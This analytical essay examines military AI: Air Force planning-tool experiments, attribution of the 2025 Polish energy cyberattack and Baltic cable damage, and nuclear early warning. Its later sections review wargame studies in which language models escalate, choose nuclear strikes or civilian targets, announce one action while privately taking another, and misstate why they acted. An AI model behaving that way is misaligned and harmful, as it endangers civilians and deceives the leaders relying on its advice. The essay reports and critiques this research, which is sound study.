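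The 97 percent is the best tool's score, and the Air Force hasn't published the other tools' scores or an average. In its statement, it doesn't say who judged validity, by what standard, how many plans they judged, or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from but not perfect. The speed figures are imprecise too, since the programme's director also claimed a drop from 19 minutes to under one, which would be a cut of about 95 percent.

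The conditions also favoured the machines, as the director, Colonel John Ohlund, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Most of the people knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and the sea, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people often forgot or misremembered under pressure. Much of the machines' advantage may therefore have come from better recall of the briefing. Such recall is useful in a real headquarters, but experienced staff working with familiar equipment would have less to memorise.

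The tools did less well in the second run, in the summer of 2025, when the task was to match weapons to targets. They produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. But Major General Robert Claude (no connection with the AI model) said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that not all of the tools' options were viable. He gave the example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a cloudy day. This error looks more like a missing constraint than a hallucination, the term in the headline. A reviewer would need to know both the weapon and the forecast to notice it.

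The simulation in the third run couldn't fully include weather, so organisers added effects such as closed airfields by hand. A tool could score 97 percent in that run without having learned which sensors work through cloud, so the run didn't show that anyone had solved this problem.

Henley's official account of the second run, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favorable, describing the software's accuracy as "on par" with people's. General Claude's criticism may be compatible with that, since people's plans can also be poor. In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent. Programmers had only two weeks to build the tools, so early mistakes are weak evidence of what a finished product could do.

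How much time the tools save depends on how staff check the output. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to check each option and 70 percent are valid. Checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the people took to write three. An officer who stopped at the first valid option would need about three minutes on average. That would save a lot of time, but the order of the software's list would largely determine which plan the officer chose.

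Producing more options can make this worse. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person reviewing them at that rate would have 0.6 seconds for each. Staff would have to let software discard nearly all of them, so the quality of the filtering would matter more than the number of solutions.

Later experiments linked several tools. In May 2026, one tool identified objects, another matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third produced courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia said one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and the team could now complete five or six in that time, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Some of that gain may have come from the week's practice, and the Air Force was still analysing the data.

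Linking tools lets errors build up. A chain of three steps, each right 97 percent of the time, will be right about 91 percent of the time if the errors are unrelated and nobody corrects them. The Air Force's model of how to reach an executable plan has 13 steps, and generating courses of action is only one of them. At 97 percent each, all 13 would be right about two-thirds of the time. Checks between steps could raise that figure but would slow the process somewhat.

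The latest run, in July 2026, had a joint Air Force and Space Force crew. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for time or validity. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to real command, but judges will find it harder to say which plans are valid.

None of the tools in the third run was ready for operational use, but headquarters are already adopting other software. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for Maven, and several senior headquarters now brief their generals directly from its screens. KRADOS appears to be the only one of the newer Air Force air-tasking tools listed by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco that runs on live data in operations centres. They also suggest that AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks by themselves, might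 help process mission reports and damage assessments, but they advise against building the planning system around one large agent that does everything.

### Whether planners keep the skill to judge a plan

An officer who has spent years building air plans by hand knows where they go wrong. She may see that a tanker has no fuel to spare or that two formations will reach the same airspace at the same time. If software builds every plan, her successors may never learn to spot these problems, and will have to approve plans they couldn't have written. This loss of skill could go unnoticed for years, because officers trained the old way would still be catching the mistakes.

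Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite research linking heavy reliance on AI tools to lower critical-thinking scores. This is a correlation, and people who already think less critically may rely on the tools more. The Patriot officers whose air-tracking skills faded when they stopped practising are a closer military parallel, but tracking aircraft is a different kind of task from planning. Neither case shows what happens to a planning staff that relies on AI for several years.

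Supporters reply that the software takes over tedious work and leaves more time for judgement. Assigning radio frequencies to 300 aircraft probably teaches an officer little about strategy. Planners could use the hours saved to question assumptions or prepare another option. Nguyen said that the AI "didn't replace us". An instructor at the Army War College told War Room that asking students to criticise AI answers could develop their critical thinking.

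War Room's evidence comes from a trial of an AI adviser. Two people at the college, one of whom had developed the adviser, described the trial. During a wargame, a student asked the adviser how long a mechanised battalion would take to drive from a port to its objective. It estimated about six hours and suggested ways to help the movement, which led a Marine to propose a change to the plan. The article doesn't report whether the change improved the plan, or how the group would have done without the adviser.

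In the classroom, an instructor asked the adviser for the three main points of a lesson. As he wrote them on the whiteboard, he noticed that it had left out two principles and that another point needed clarifying. The discussion that followed was apparently better as a result, which supports the case for criticising AI answers. But he noticed the gaps because he already knew the subject. Students who had learned it only from the adviser might have accepted the three points as complete.

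The argument that software frees time to think also depends on what commanders do with that time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count smaller staffs among the benefits, but warn that leaders may underestimate how many people and how much time difficult judgements need. If a headquarters cuts its planners from ten to three because the software is fast, those three may have no more time to think than before.

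There is too little public evidence to tell whether planners who use the software lose their own planning skill. Researchers could test this directly by asking planners who have used the software for a year to find planted faults in a plan without it, then comparing their results with those of equally experienced planners who have worked by hand. In the meantime, a headquarters could have its staff occasionally build a plan without the software, which would also prepare them for network failures.

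## Cyberattack, sabotage and disinformation below open war

When a control network fails, an undersea cable breaks or a false video of an artillery attack spreads in peacetime, officials first have to work out whether it was an attack. Equipment breaks, crews drag anchors by mistake, and people share false videos that they believe. If it was an attack, officials also need to identify the attacker, whom an air planner in wartime would already know, and work out whether the attack is connected to other events and what response would be proportionate.

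People responding to an incident can take some steps before they know who caused it or why. A technician can disconnect an infected computer without knowing who infected it, and a coast guard can order a ship to raise its anchor without knowing why the anchor is down. A minister needs much better evidence to accuse a foreign government.

### Which responses can be automatic

A simple rule gives the level of certainty that a response needs:

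**act if the chance of an attack is above: harm of acting wrongly ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + harm of failing to act)**

Suppose disconnecting a healthy laptop wastes an hour of work, while leaving an infected one connected leads to 99 hours of repairs. Disconnecting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of infection is above 1 percent. Software can do it without human approval, because a technician can reconnect the laptop later. If accusing the wrong state of an attack would do four times as much harm as failing to accuse the right one, an accusation is worthwhile only when the chance that the accused state is responsible is above 80 percent. Nobody can measure diplomatic harm this precisely, so someone with political authority has to judge it.

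| Response | If it turns out to be a mistake | A sensible split |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect an office computer | Staff reconnect it and lose some work | Software acts; a person reviews it afterwards |
| Cut off a power plant's controls | Operators may lose sight of running machinery | Software warns; the operators decide |
| Order a ship to raise its anchor | The ship loses a few hours | Software could pick out the ship; an officer gives the order |
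| Label a video as false | Officials withdraw the label but lose some trust | Software could find copies; a person checks the original |
| Name a state or impose sanctions | A retraction may not repair relations | Software could organise the evidence; ministers decide |
| Strike back | Nobody can undo the damage, and the other side may retaliate | Political leaders decide |

Even disconnecting cannot be fully reversed if something urgent depended on the connection. An attacker who learns what triggers an automatic cut-off could also fake the trigger, causing damage through the defender's own software.

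### Poland, 29 December 2025

During snowstorms late in the year, an intruder tried to destroy data and equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national team that handles computer security incidents, describes the attack and an earlier break-in at the heating plant. Somebody had been inside the plant's network between March and July and had stolen its database of user accounts. The plant's security software detected a likely attempt to steal passwords, but it is unclear what staff did about it. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same intruder was behind both incidents.

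On 29 December the intruder used the plant's administration system to send out a *wiper*, a program that destroys files. The antivirus software did not recognise it, but the security software stopped it using *canary files*, which trigger an alert when a program starts to change them. By then the wiper was already running on more than 100 machines. The software also blocked a slightly altered version that the intruder tried later that day. ESET's *Russian Sandworm group attacks energy company in Poland with DynoWiper* credits an ESET product with blocking the attack, and CERT Polska's account agrees that security software of this kind did so. CERT Polska reports no use of AI in the defence, and canary files can work with a fixed rule.

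AI might have helped earlier by flagging unusual activity. The intruder made this difficult by working mostly in business hours during the first intrusion and by moving between machines with the same remote-access tool as the plant's staff. A model could still have flagged an account taking screenshots of one machine after another, but administrators sometimes do unusual things too, so a person would have had to investigate before anyone locked the account of an engineer running a heating plant in winter.

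At the wind and solar farms, the intruder logged in with default passwords and disabled the controllers. The farms kept generating electricity, but grid operators could no longer communicate with them or control them remotely. Security software that automatically cut off the same substations could have caused much the same loss of contact.

In August, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a smaller heating plant. The attack shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system, but the operators' quick response kept the outage short and the heat on for 50,000 residents. Investigators took more than three months to find out how the intruder had got in.

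Identifying the attacker took longer still. CERT Polska is only allowed to describe an attacker's methods and point to a likely group, according to the Associated Press' *Poland faced a surge in cyberattacks in 2025* (2026). CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attack largely matched those of a group that the FBI links to Centre 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service, the FSB. ESET studied the wiper and attributed it, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, a group that the US government links to Russian military intelligence. CERT Polska thought the wiper's similarities to Sandworm's tools were too general to show whether that group took part. Because both analyses point to Russia, the public case against Russia is stronger than the case against either the FSB or military intelligence.

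Software had blocked the wiper without waiting for a person, but the EU did not blame Centre 16 until 13 July 2026, 196 days after the attack. That day, the EU sanctioned nine people and four organisations, and the UK sanctioned 24 people and organisations, over this and other operations, according to Help Net Security's *EU and UK blacklist Russia's cyber operators over efforts to destabilize Europe* (2026).

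They also had to decide how serious the attack was. The British government said it could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia Accused of Plotting Winter Blackout for 500,000 Europeans*. CERT Polska calculated that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid. It also gave a figure of nearly half a million, but this was the number of heating customers served by the large plant. The British claim may rest on secret intelligence, but on the public evidence a response scaled to a blackout would have been too strong.

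### Counting one clue twice

Suppose analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that a certain state is behind an attack, based on its past behaviour. They then find that the attacker used a server linked to that state's hackers. That link would appear in 80 percent of attacks by the state and 20 percent of attacks by anyone else. Of 100 similar attacks, the state would be behind 30, and the link would appear in 24 of those. It would also appear in 14 of the other 70. The state is therefore responsible in 24 of the 38 cases with the link, or 63 percent.

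Headquarters may hear of the discovery twice, once from a security company and once from an ally that read the company's report. Software that counts the two messages as separate discoveries will multiply the odds by four twice instead of once.

| Times the clue is counted | Odds that the state is responsible | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 30 to 70 | 30% |
| Once | 120 to 70 | 63% |
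| Twice | 480 to 70 | 87% |
| Four times | 7,680 to 70 | 99% |

Counting the clue twice raises the estimate above the earlier example's 80 percent threshold for an accusation, even though there is no new evidence.

Systems that merge data make this mistake easy. They convert reports into a common format, which may drop the note of where the information came from. A language model may then summarise two versions of the same report in different words, so that they look unrelated. Cisco calls the group whose servers CERT Polska recognised "Static Tundra", while CrowdStrike calls it "Berserk Bear", Microsoft "Ghost Blizzard" and Symantec "Dragonfly". Software that doesn't link these names could count one finding four times, or split the evidence about one group among four. Official statements can mislead in the same way. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace*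 (2026) welcomed the EU's accusation and repeated parts of it, which adds diplomatic support but no separate finding.

Analysts can avoid double counting by recording the origin of every item and counting items with the same origin once. This is harder when reports overlap only partly. If a second company examined the same server but had its own records of the traffic, its report would add some evidence. Suppose that, given the first report, the second is 1.5 times as likely if the state is responsible as if it is not. The estimate then rises from 63 to 72 percent, rather than to the 87 percent analysts would get by treating the reports as independent. Allies often hide their sources to protect them, so an analyst may have to ask whether two reports share an origin and accept a yes or no without details.

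### Planted evidence

An attacker who knows which clues analysts look for can plant them. In the example, the server link appears in 20 percent of attacks by others. If a quarter of the other attackers deliberately planted such a link to frame the state, it would appear in 40 percent of all attacks by others. The link would then be only twice as likely to appear if the state was responsible as if it was not, and the estimate would reach 46 percent instead of 63. Double counting makes this deception easier, because one planted clue can reach analysts through several feeds.

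The intruder in the Polish case used misleading labels to hide, not to frame anyone. One new firewall rule was named "Microsoft Update", and another imitated the name of an institution already in the settings. A person or program skimming the rules could easily take either for routine. CERT Polska also warns that attackers can forge a program's build date, although in this case the dates fitted the attack.

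Attackers can also use AI to leave fewer clues. CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote much of the script that destroyed files at the manufacturing company. The script was poorly written, since its shortcut for overwriting files was slower than overwriting them completely. But it had no distinctive features, so investigators could not use it to identify its author.

### The *Fitburg*, 31 December 2025

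Two days after the Polish attack, at about 5 a.m., the Finnish telecoms company Elisa discovered a fault in a cable between Finland and Estonia. It alerted the Border Guard, according to UNN's *Underwater communication cable between Estonia and Finland damaged*. The Maritime Executive's *Finland Prosecutes Captain and Bosun in Anchor Dragging Incident* reports that the Coast Guard first identified three ships and within hours settled on the *Fitburg*, a cargo ship sailing from St Petersburg to Israel with its anchor down. The Coast Guard ordered the ship to stop and raise the anchor, and Finnish troops boarded. These accounts credit the company and the Coast Guard and mention no AI.

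Officials said that day that the damage could have been accidental (The Maritime Executive, 2025). Elisa's other routes kept its services running, and the company said that only customers leasing a direct channel might notice, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Undersea communications cable damaged in Gulf of Finland* (2025). The spare cables limited the disruption and reduced the pressure on officials to establish the cause quickly.

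Helsinki police took over the investigation, and on 5 November 2026 a court sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the bosun to two years and ten months. The anchor was up when the ship left port and the anchor's lock worked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian captain among 2 crew found guilty by Finnish court* (2026). The court found that both men must have known the anchor was dragging. It crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline over about 130 km and damaged two of the cables. PortNews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain and Azerbaijani bosun for Baltic cable damage* adds that the bosun helped keep the ship moving with its anchor down for about two hours after the authorities first made contact.

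Both men deny wrongdoing, and the ruling is not final. The reported findings cover what they knew and did, not whether a government sent them. English accounts translate the offence as either "aggravated sabotage" or "aggravated criminal damage", so the word "sabotage" in a headline does not show that a state was involved.

The two hours suggest why an order to raise an anchor is so useful. It limits the damage, places little burden on an innocent crew, and produces evidence about intent. The order also mattered in the case of the *Eagle S*, a tanker accused of breaking a power cable and four telecoms cables on 25 December 2024. Its crew told the Coast Guard that the anchors were secure, and then faults appeared on four more cables. A district court attributed the damage to negligence and found that Finland had no jurisdiction. The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened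 by Helsinki Appeals Court* reports that an appeal court revived the case in August 2026, ruling that the events stopped being a maritime accident once the Coast Guard had told the crew to raise the anchor. The officers blamed an engine problem for the ship's loss of speed, and no court has yet decided whether they were guilty.

### Whether events are connected

The Polish attack and the Finnish cable damage happened two days apart, but that is weak evidence of a link. The Associated Press has tracked around 200 incidents across Europe since February 2022 that Western officials blame on Russia, or about one every nine days. If these were spread at random, each would have more than a one-in-three chance of falling within two days of another. Software that searches for patterns in time will find many such pairs.

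Shared tools are better evidence of a link. CERT Polska found identical malware at a solar or wind farm and the large heating plant, and logins from the same address at several organisations. It has no similar evidence connecting the farms to the *Fitburg*. The European Union's *Hybrid threats / Russia* describes Russian activities as parts of broader, coordinated campaigns. That may accurately describe policy, but it doesn't show that someone ordered these two events together. An analyst who assumes someone did may then overcount the evidence by using each event to support conclusions about the other.

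### What governments have fielded

The clearest example of AI in this field is Nordic Warden, which the UK Ministry of Defence announced in January 2025 on behalf of the Joint Expeditionary Force, a group of ten northern European countries. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the system combines several kinds of data, including the positions that ships broadcast, to calculate the risk posed by each ship entering an area of interest. It then warns the force's members and NATO allies. According to gCaptain, the British defence secretary said it would help against sabotage and extreme negligence. This aim is sensible because a dragging anchor needs the same first response whatever the crew intended.

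The Ministry gave no detection or false-alarm rate when it announced Nordic Warden, and it is unclear whether anyone has evaluated the system independently. The accounts of the *Fitburg* case don't mention Nordic Warden, so the case is not evidence of how well the system works.

A system could raise many false alarms and still be useful. Suppose ships make 50,000 passages over a group of cables each year, two of them with an anchor dragging. If software catches both but also flags one harmless passage in 500, it will raise about 100 false alarms a year. Checking these by radio would take about two calls a week, which is manageable, but boarding 100 innocent ships would not be. A crew can also switch off its ship's position signal or broadcast a false one, so the software needs radar or another source that the crew doesn't control.

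NATO has also sent frigates, aircraft and naval drones to the Baltic, according to Reuters in MarineLink's *Finnish Police Suspect Four People in Subsea Cable Breach* (2026). The *Fitburg* case shows that a ship could still drag its anchor a long way before anyone stopped it, but not how many crews the patrols deterred.

Influence campaigns are harder to measure. Software can search for the earliest copy of a video, signs of computer generation, and accounts that post the same words at the same time. But a real clip from an older war would pass a test for computer generation and still mislead people about current events. Accounts that post together may belong to a foreign agency or a fan club. A person has to establish what the video shows and decide whether a public denial would calm people or spread the video further.

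In July 2026 the UK sanctioned ten people behind Rybar, a media network that it accuses of interfering in elections in Moldova and Armenia. IBTimes UK doesn't report how investigators traced the network, so the case doesn't show how well AI detects such campaigns. It is unclear whether any government has published error rates for its own tools against real campaigns. These rates are hard to measure because a government can't count the campaigns it missed. A government could get a partial answer by having one team run a harmless imitation campaign on a closed copy of a social network and measuring how much of it another team's software finds.

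## Crises and nuclear warning

The EU took 196 days to blame a Russian unit for the cyberattack on Poland. A leader who is told that nuclear missiles are on their way has to judge within minutes whether the report is true. Amoroso and colleagues' figure of under 30 minutes for the flight fits a missile fired from another continent. A submarine can fire from much closer. Over short distances, a missile on its most efficient path takes roughly

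**flight time = √(2 × distance ÷ gravity)**

From 2,000 km away, that is about 11 minutes, and a missile on a lower, flatter path would arrive sooner.

The table uses invented but plausible figures for the steps that take up part of the flight.

| Step | Missile from another continent | Missile from a submarine 2,000 km away |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 min | 11 min |
| Detect and confirm the launch | 3 min | 3 min |
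| Reach the leader and advisers | 5 min | 5 min |
| Send an order and get missiles off the ground | 8 min | 8 min |
| Left for the decision | 14 min | None (5 min short) |

This deadline applies only to a leader who wants to fire land-based missiles before the incoming ones destroy them. A country with submarines hidden at sea can wait and find out what happened before responding hours later. Faster software makes a modest difference. If it confirmed the launch in one minute instead of three, the leader would have 16 minutes in the first case and still none in the second.

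### Four jobs for software

Early warning is the job closest to a nuclear launch. A model could search satellite and radar data for the heat and movement of a missile. Nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train the model on missile tests, space launches and simulations.

Assessing a rival's intentions starts days or weeks before a launch warning. Software could combine troop movements, intercepted messages and speeches to estimate whether an attack is coming. People have more time to check this estimate than a launch warning, but the task is harder because a large exercise and preparations for war can look alike until the last moment.

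A language model could also draft the options that a leader sees. If it lists only strikes, from limited to full, and leaves out waiting or calling the other government, the leader may not think of those alternatives in the time available. Most of the simulations described below test a similar task.

The last job, transmitting orders, comes after the decision. Software has to confirm that an order is genuine and route it through whatever communication links still work. It shouldn't exercise judgement, so software with fixed rules suits the job better than a model that might reword the order.

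### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

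Petrov did not control any missiles. If he had passed the warning on as real, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do. His report mattered because they would have had only minutes to question it. He later said he had been far from certain, and much of the public account comes from him.

Petrov had a few minutes to think, a second kind of sensor and an idea of what an attack should look like. Engineers could write the same idea into software as a rule, for example by having it discount a launch of only a few missiles. But an enemy who learned the rule could begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership, so the reasoning that was right that night could miss a real attack.

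### Language models as national leaders

Researchers cannot observe nuclear wars, so they study simulated ones. They mostly measure *escalation*, which the strategist Herman Kahn described as a competition in risk-taking and resolve, according to Stanford HAI (2024).

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues published an early and influential test of language models in this setting. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how five models, tested separately, each controlled eight invented countries in a 14-day simulation that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war. All five models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted the jumps in escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms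 Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all now several generations old.

The same year, in *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues had 107 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China and simulated the same players with language models. They compared the military responses each group chose. Nuclear weapons were not among the options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. The human players are a great strength of this study, because a model's aggression is hard to interpret without knowing what people would do in the same game.

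In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted Rivera's method to measure harm to civilians. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each ran 30 simulations of an air war among six unnamed countries, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. In each of 14 turns, every country took up to three actions from a list of 30 that included strikes on military bases, power stations and hospitals.

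Llama chose at least one strike on a purely civilian target in about two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 such strikes per run, respectively. Only the difference between Llama's and Gemini's averages was statistically clear. The region made no detectable difference. Drinkall also gave each non-military target an expected death toll based on past attacks, and the average for the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A single-decision test would miss this increase.

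The benchmark does not measure nuclear escalation, and its death tolls are useful only for comparing models. Its list of actions included "refugee camp" as a target, an option a competent military staff should never offer. A model that picks it has failed badly, but the result does not show how often a model would propose such a target unprompted.

### Nuclear crises simulated in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. The crises included a challenge to an alliance, a contest for resources and a threat to a regime's survival. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an action and then privately chose one, which could differ from the one it announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war,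 and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not know it was an accident.

Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. The counts below are calculated from Payne's percentages. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic strikes hit the enemy's homeland.

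| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both through accidents |

King's College London, Payne's university, reports that 95 percent of the games included tactical nuclear use. That figure must count games in which either side used tactical nuclear weapons, since the three models together used them in only 32 of 42 appearances. GPT-5.2's two all-out wars resulted from the accident rule, which raised its choices to the maximum. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider tactical campaign in the other. Both choices were extreme, but only Gemini chose all-out war.

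Deadlines appeared to change GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With one, it used them in all eight appearances and won six of eight games against other models. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the story. Still, a model that looks restrained in a test without a deadline may not stay restrained under the deadline of a missile crisis.

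Eight of the options were concessions, from a small gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever picked one. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Some of this behaviour may come from the instructions. Payne gave one of the two leaders a risk-tolerant and unpredictable character, and a model playing that leader then described unpredictability as a useful tool. In one scenario, Payne also told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. A person asked to play the same role might also have acted recklessly.

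League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found much calmer behaviour. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without nuclear demonstrations. When they told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

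They ran each version only a few times, so the result is only a hypothesis. There are two other possible explanations. The tendency may lie in the models themselves, or it may come from training texts full of writing about deterrence and coercion. League and Dawson say a few hundred runs of one model could help tell these explanations apart, by varying whether the players have assigned goals and whether they choose from a list. Repeating a single set-up could not do this, because every run would have the same bias.

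### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and wording to make 9,514 questions. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. On each escalation question, the models had to recommend one of five responses, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons.

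Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 percent of the escalation answers were a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. The researchers worry that software that suggests nuclear threats this readily could help normalize them.

The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43 percent of escalation questions, and on 24 percent they were split between nuclear and non-nuclear. DeepSeek's answers were split this way on 42 percent, so an adviser who asked it once and passed on the answer could be reporting little more than chance. But a consistent model is not necessarily restrained. Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers.

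The answers depended more on which country was deciding than on the wording. With North Korea deciding, 31 percent of answers were nuclear threats or use, compared with 10 percent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias. The rate rose by up to eight percentage points, depending on the model, when added sentences said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

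Multiple-choice questions leave out many diplomatic options. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers and 39 percent of the others. The alternatives they proposed often combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as talks backed by pressure. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it can show that models differ but not which of them gives sensible advice.

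Payne's 95 percent and this benchmark's figure of under 2 percent partly measure different things. Payne's games averaged almost 16 turns, with two choices per turn. If a model used nuclear weapons in a random 1 percent of its choices, about 27 percent of games that long would include nuclear use. Differences in the models tested, the opponent, the deadlines and the assigned goals probably explain the rest of the gap.

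Together, the simulations give good reason not to let a language model make nuclear decisions, and to distrust any single answer from one. They don't show how likely a model would be to recommend a strike in a real crisis, because a government would use a particular version with its own instructions and documents, and nobody has publicly tested that combination.

### What advice does to the person who gets it

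Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He was more concerned that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. The harm a model does depends on more than how aggressive its advice is, since a leader may ignore that advice, and even a mild model can do great harm by wrongly reporting an attack. To measure a model's influence, researchers have to give people its advice and see whether their decisions change.

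In an undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao presented 113 participants with five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, allowing one minute and 45 seconds for each. In every crisis, participants saw 25 warning signs, estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the signs did not point to high risk, but an AI adviser estimated a 67 percent chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

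| Group | Share that struck first in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 8.8% |
| Adviser that had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
| Adviser that had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

The percentages fit groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, so the main result rests on 11 people choosing to strike instead of about three. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and no group received the same advice from a human, who might have been just as persuasive. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice about aircraft better than the public did, which suggests that trained officers might also do better here, but presidents and prime ministers rarely have that training.

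The third group's result is encouraging because one visible failure during practice seems to have been enough to make people check the evidence again. This is direct but limited support for deliberately including bad recommendations in training. The last crisis contained only a misleading warning, so the result does not show whether the same people would then have dismissed a correct one.

Tao also gave the test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each model ten times per condition. Without an adviser, neither model struck in the fifth crisis. With the reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 struck in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine strikes, GPT-3.5 cited the warning signs as its reason and did not mention the advice. If one model summarised another's warning without mentioning the source, a leader could count the same warning twice.

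Other experiments have tested how people act when they know AI is involved. *Algorithms and Influence* reports two survey experiments in which the use of AI by friendly or rival forces affected the crisis decisions of American national security experts. In 2023, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* put players with at least ten years' experience through simulated crises and randomly varied what they knew about a rival's AI. These differences had no observable effect on their strategy. Neither result contradicts Tao's, because knowing that a rival has AI differs from receiving advice from an AI.

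### How faster assessment could start a war or stop one

Early warning is safer when two kinds of sensor have to agree. Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days. Now suppose one AI model interprets both feeds, and one in ten false alarms on either feed also appears on the other. A shared false alarm would then occur about once in 10,000 days, a hundred times as often.

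Two countries can also set off each other's alarms. Suppose one country's software wrongly classifies an exercise as preparation for an attack, and its generals move their missiles out of their bases as a precaution. The other country's software reports the movement as a threat, so that country raises its own alert level. The first country's software then treats the alert as further evidence of an attack. People have made this mistake without computers, but software on both sides could repeat the cycle several times before either government realised how the crisis began.

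A false alarm is more dangerous when leaders fear losing the chance to respond. Under the same rule as for cyber responses, if firing at a false alarm would be 1,000 times as harmful as waiting during a real attack, a leader should fire only when more than 99.9 percent sure the attack is real. A leader who expects to lose every missile by waiting may judge firing at a false alarm to be only four times as harmful as waiting during a real attack, which lowers the required certainty to 80 percent. AI could increase that fear by making hidden submarines and mobile launchers easier to find, even if it were never used in the warning system. The race to shorten checks would add to the pressure.

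Speed can also prevent a war if people use the time it saves to check the evidence. If software recognised a space launch, or a reflection like the one in 1983, within seconds, it could correct the warning before the leader received it. Better assessment in the days before a warning could show that a rival's forces were returning to base. In both cases, the benefit depends on showing people evidence against an attack as prominently as evidence for one.

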